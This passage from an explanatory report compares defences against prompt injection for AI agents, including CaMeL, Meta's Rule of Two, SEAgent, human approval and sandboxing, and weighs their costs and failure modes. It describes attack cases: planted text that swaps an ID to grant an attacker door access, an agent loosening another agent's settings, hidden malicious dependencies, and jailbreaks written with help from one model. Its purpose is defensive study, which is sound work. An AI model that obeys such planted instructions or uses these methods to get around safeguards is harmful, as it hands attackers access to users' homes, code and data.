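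The Google DeepMind paper acknowledges that prompt injection remains unsolved, partly because users have to write and maintain CaMeL's security policies. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, admits that he still struggles with such policies. He is nevertheless enthusiastic about CaMeL, which he notes builds on his own design, mainly because it doesn't rely on another AI model to recognise attacks. He argues that a detector that catches 99% of attacks would still fail, because an attacker will keep looking for the other 1%.

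CaMeL also can't guarantee that the content of a permitted action is correct. An instruction hidden in a calendar can change the text of an email the user wants to send to their boss, though it can't redirect the email. In the coding example, a wrong explanation from Gemini could end up in the project's documentation without breaking any rule about where data may go.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, bypassed CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the assistant to let her daughter in, using an ID from a recent message. Text planted in the message replaced the ID with the attacker's, and the assistant granted the attacker access. They mention no policy on who may receive access, and a strict one could have stopped the attack. But the assistant didn't already know the daughter's ID, so a strict policy would have required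 the owner to approve the one it found, and she might have had no way to tell that it was wrong.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** It processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change things or communicate with the outside.

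If a task needs all three, the agent should be supervised, for example by needing a person's approval. The rule is meant to keep a stranger's text from causing harm through the agent's access to something valuable.

The offline coding agent has all three properties because it reads Gemini's answers, works on the company's private code and edits files. Being offline removes only the communication half of C. To satisfy the rule, the company could stop the agent from reading outside text, give it a copy of the project with nothing sensitive in it, or have it suggest changes for a programmer to make.

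Meta's example of a coding agent gives up A, the ability to process untrustworthy inputs. The agent works across internal systems with little human involvement, and software filters its inputs by author. People review material that the filter has blocked by mistake. Filtering by author would be hard with a Gemini tool, because a search answer may combine the work of many unknown authors.

Starting a new session resets the count because the agent gets a fresh context. In the coding example, though, the agent starts its next session by reading the shared notes file, which may contain a planted instruction.

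Meta's examples each concern a single agent, and a company that counts properties one agent at a time can miss a dangerous combination. In the earlier invoice example, the inbox agent has only A, the finance agent has B and C, and the mail agent has only C, so each appears to pass. But the company should count the inbox agent's messages as untrustworthy input, since a stranger may have written what they contain. The finance agent then has all three properties and fails.

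Meta doesn't present the rule as complete protection. The rule doesn't cover less serious results of an injection, such as misinformation in an answer, and it won't help if a person approves every request without reading it.

### Tools, teams, settings and approval

Removing a tool from an agent protects against all three roles of the connected model, because the agent can't take the action, whatever prompted it to try. A tool may allow more than its name suggests, though. The file-search tool in Lupinacci and colleagues' smaller test could also start programs. The coding agent could be allowed to edit only the part of the project it is working on, with the security checks kept elsewhere. A programmer would then have to make any changes outside that part.

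Putting agents in separate teams limits which agents can pass work to each other. This would have kept the ticket-sorting agent in the ServiceNow test from passing work to the agent that read protected records. However, separation also prevents useful cooperation, and it does nothing about agents that share files.

Shared files are a particular problem when they contain settings, as Rehberger and Kaplan showed by having one coding agent loosen another's restrictions. These settings are safest where neither agent can write to them. The security company Sophos describes a tool called nono that uses the core of the operating system to block an agent's access to sensitive locations, so the model can't override the restriction. Some agents also offer sandboxes, but the user has to turn them on. According to OpenClaw's documentation, its sandbox isn't a perfect boundary.

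A person who has to approve each action can stop it no matter who proposed it, but people get tired. Suppose, for illustration, that a coding agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious. The programmer would see a malicious request about once every 50 days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. Willison points out that even careful people make mistakes when tired, citing Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

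An alert programmer can also miss the harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that adds a line of code that depends on a malicious package, rather than asking to download it. The programmer then downloads the package when the program fails to build. Approval therefore works best for a few clear actions, such as making a payment, and worst for reviewing large amounts of code.

### Access rules that follow a request's origin

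Ji and colleagues designed SEAgent to stop confused deputy attacks by checking where a request came from. In their main example, a user installs a search agent from an outside source. The agent has hidden instructions to ask the household's smart-lock agent to open the front door before each search. The search agent can't operate the lock itself, but the smart-lock agent obeys its request.

SEAgent keeps a directed graph of each round of work, with an arrow for every message between agents, every tool call and every result. Before a tool runs, it compares the graph with a set of rules. The rule for this case blocks a tool *t* if the graph contains

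*a* → … → *t*, where *integrity*(*a*) = unverified and *sensitivity*(*t*) ≠ low

and *a* is any agent. The dots can stand for any number of trusted agents, so passing the request through the smart-lock agent doesn't help the attacker. A similar rule covers outside text. After a tool has returned unverified external material, an agent can't use that material to trigger a tool that writes or runs something of moderate or high sensitivity. Somebody has to label every agent and tool beforehand. In the tests, a language model proposed labels and people corrected them.

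On AgentDojo, planted instructions succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. If the labels are correct, SEAgent's zero follows almost directly from its rules, which block sensitive actions that follow unverified text whether or not there is an attack. It is therefore more informative to measure how much legitimate work the rules also block.

The researchers report only two false alarms on 214 ordinary tasks. In both, an agent had looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. They suggest that a real deployment could avoid these false alarms by labelling Wikipedia as trusted. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the label would also let an attacker's text through.

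In a second version of the test, which used SEAgent's memory system, protection lowered the agent's average accuracy from 73% to 68%. The loss was concentrated in tasks that needed two tools, where accuracy fell from 74% to 50%.

The evidence on confused deputies is thinner. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for these attacks, so they show the smart-lock defence only as a case study. They also ran a larger test with teams of five and nine agents, but because they left out the labels and rules, it measures the speed and usefulness of the rest of the system, not how much cooperation the rules would prevent.

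If applied to the coding agent, SEAgent's published rules would stop Gemini's answer from leading to a change in the security settings. They would also block every other edit above low sensitivity that followed from the answer, and those edits are most of the reason for asking Gemini. The company could have SEAgent ask the programmer instead of blocking the edits. But SEAgent then offers an option to allow the same pattern permanently, and a programmer who chose it to avoid further interruptions would let Gemini's answer lead to the change the attacker wants.

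SEAgent's labels also don't change while the system runs. If the web-connected assistant copies part of a malicious page into the notes file and the coding agent then reads it with a local file tool, the text would no longer count as coming from outside, because the published rule applies to external tools.

### The defences compared

The table summarises what each defence would mean for the coding agent.

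| Defence | Roles of the connected model it addresses | Cost in usefulness | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against injections | Carrier | Little | New wording, or false claims that contain no instruction |
| Detectors | Carrier, and author if the text looks like an attack | Some false alarms | The attack resembles ordinary advice |
| Fixed fields | Carrier and author; source of tasks if the tasks come from a list | No explanations or examples | A harmful choice among the permitted ones |
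| Two models, or CaMeL | Carrier | The planner can't read Gemini's answers; CaMeL also needs policies | Planted text changes a value or the content of a permitted action |
| Rule of Two | Carrier and source of tasks | The agent gives up one property or waits for a person | The company overlooks a path |
| Narrow tools and protected settings | All three | People have to do more of the work | Harm through a permitted tool |
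| Separate teams | Source of tasks | Less cooperation between agents | Shared files |
| Approval | All three, for actions | Delay | Tired reviewers, or harm hidden in code |
| Rules that follow origin | Carrier and source of tasks | Blocks many edits that follow a search | Wrong labels, or text that loses its origin |

Combining defences helps most when they fail for different reasons. Nasr and colleagues got their attacks past several detectors combined, which are similar models trained on similar examples. A company would gain more by pairing a detector with limits on the agent's tools, because wording that evades the detector doesn't give the agent a tool it lacks.

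### When the user is the attacker

Separating trusted from untrusted text protects users from other people. It does little against a user who has Gemini write jailbreaks and then sends them to an offline model, because the jailbreak arrives as the user's own request. CaMeL would treat the jailbreak as trusted input and plan from it. If the user only wants forbidden information, there may also be no tool call to block.

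A few of the designs help in narrow products. A customer-service model that can only choose among ten fixed actions can't write instructions for a weapon, whatever the customer types. Context minimisation can stop a customer from talking a sales assistant into a discount, because the software turns the request into a database search and deletes the request before the model replies. Neither design suits a general assistant, which has to answer the user's question.

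Permissions can still limit the damage to others. If a company's agent has only the same access as the employee using it, jailbreaking it won't let that employee read anyone else's files.

The developer of the target model can train it to refuse harmful requests and can filter its output. Published defences of this kind have done badly against attackers who adapt to them. Nasr and colleagues broke Circuit Breakers, which trains a model against jailbreaks, on 100% of a standard set of harmful requests, and RPO, which adds a protective prompt, on 98%. Franco reported single-digit attack success rates for Anthropic's 2026 models, but he used different attacks and a stricter definition of success.

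A company that runs the target on its own servers can also watch for the search. Methods such as PAIR send each attempt in a new conversation, so the company would have to connect the attempts through the user's account. It could then slow or suspend the account, though an attacker could respond by using several accounts. Neither Franco's tests nor those of Shi and colleagues included such monitoring, so they don't show how much it would help.

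Google could monitor for accounts that repeatedly give Gemini another model's refusals and ask for a better attempt. It could also train Gemini to decline such requests, which Gemini 2.5 Flash did not do in Hagendorff and colleagues' experiment. An attacker could respond by switching to an open model without refusal training. Monitoring would miss Jones and colleagues' method, which gives the strong model only harmless tasks.

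An offline target is harder for its developer to protect because the developer doesn't see the conversations and can't suspend users. Monitoring falls to whoever runs the machine. If that person is the attacker and the model has open weights, they can remove its safety training directly and don't need a jailbreak.
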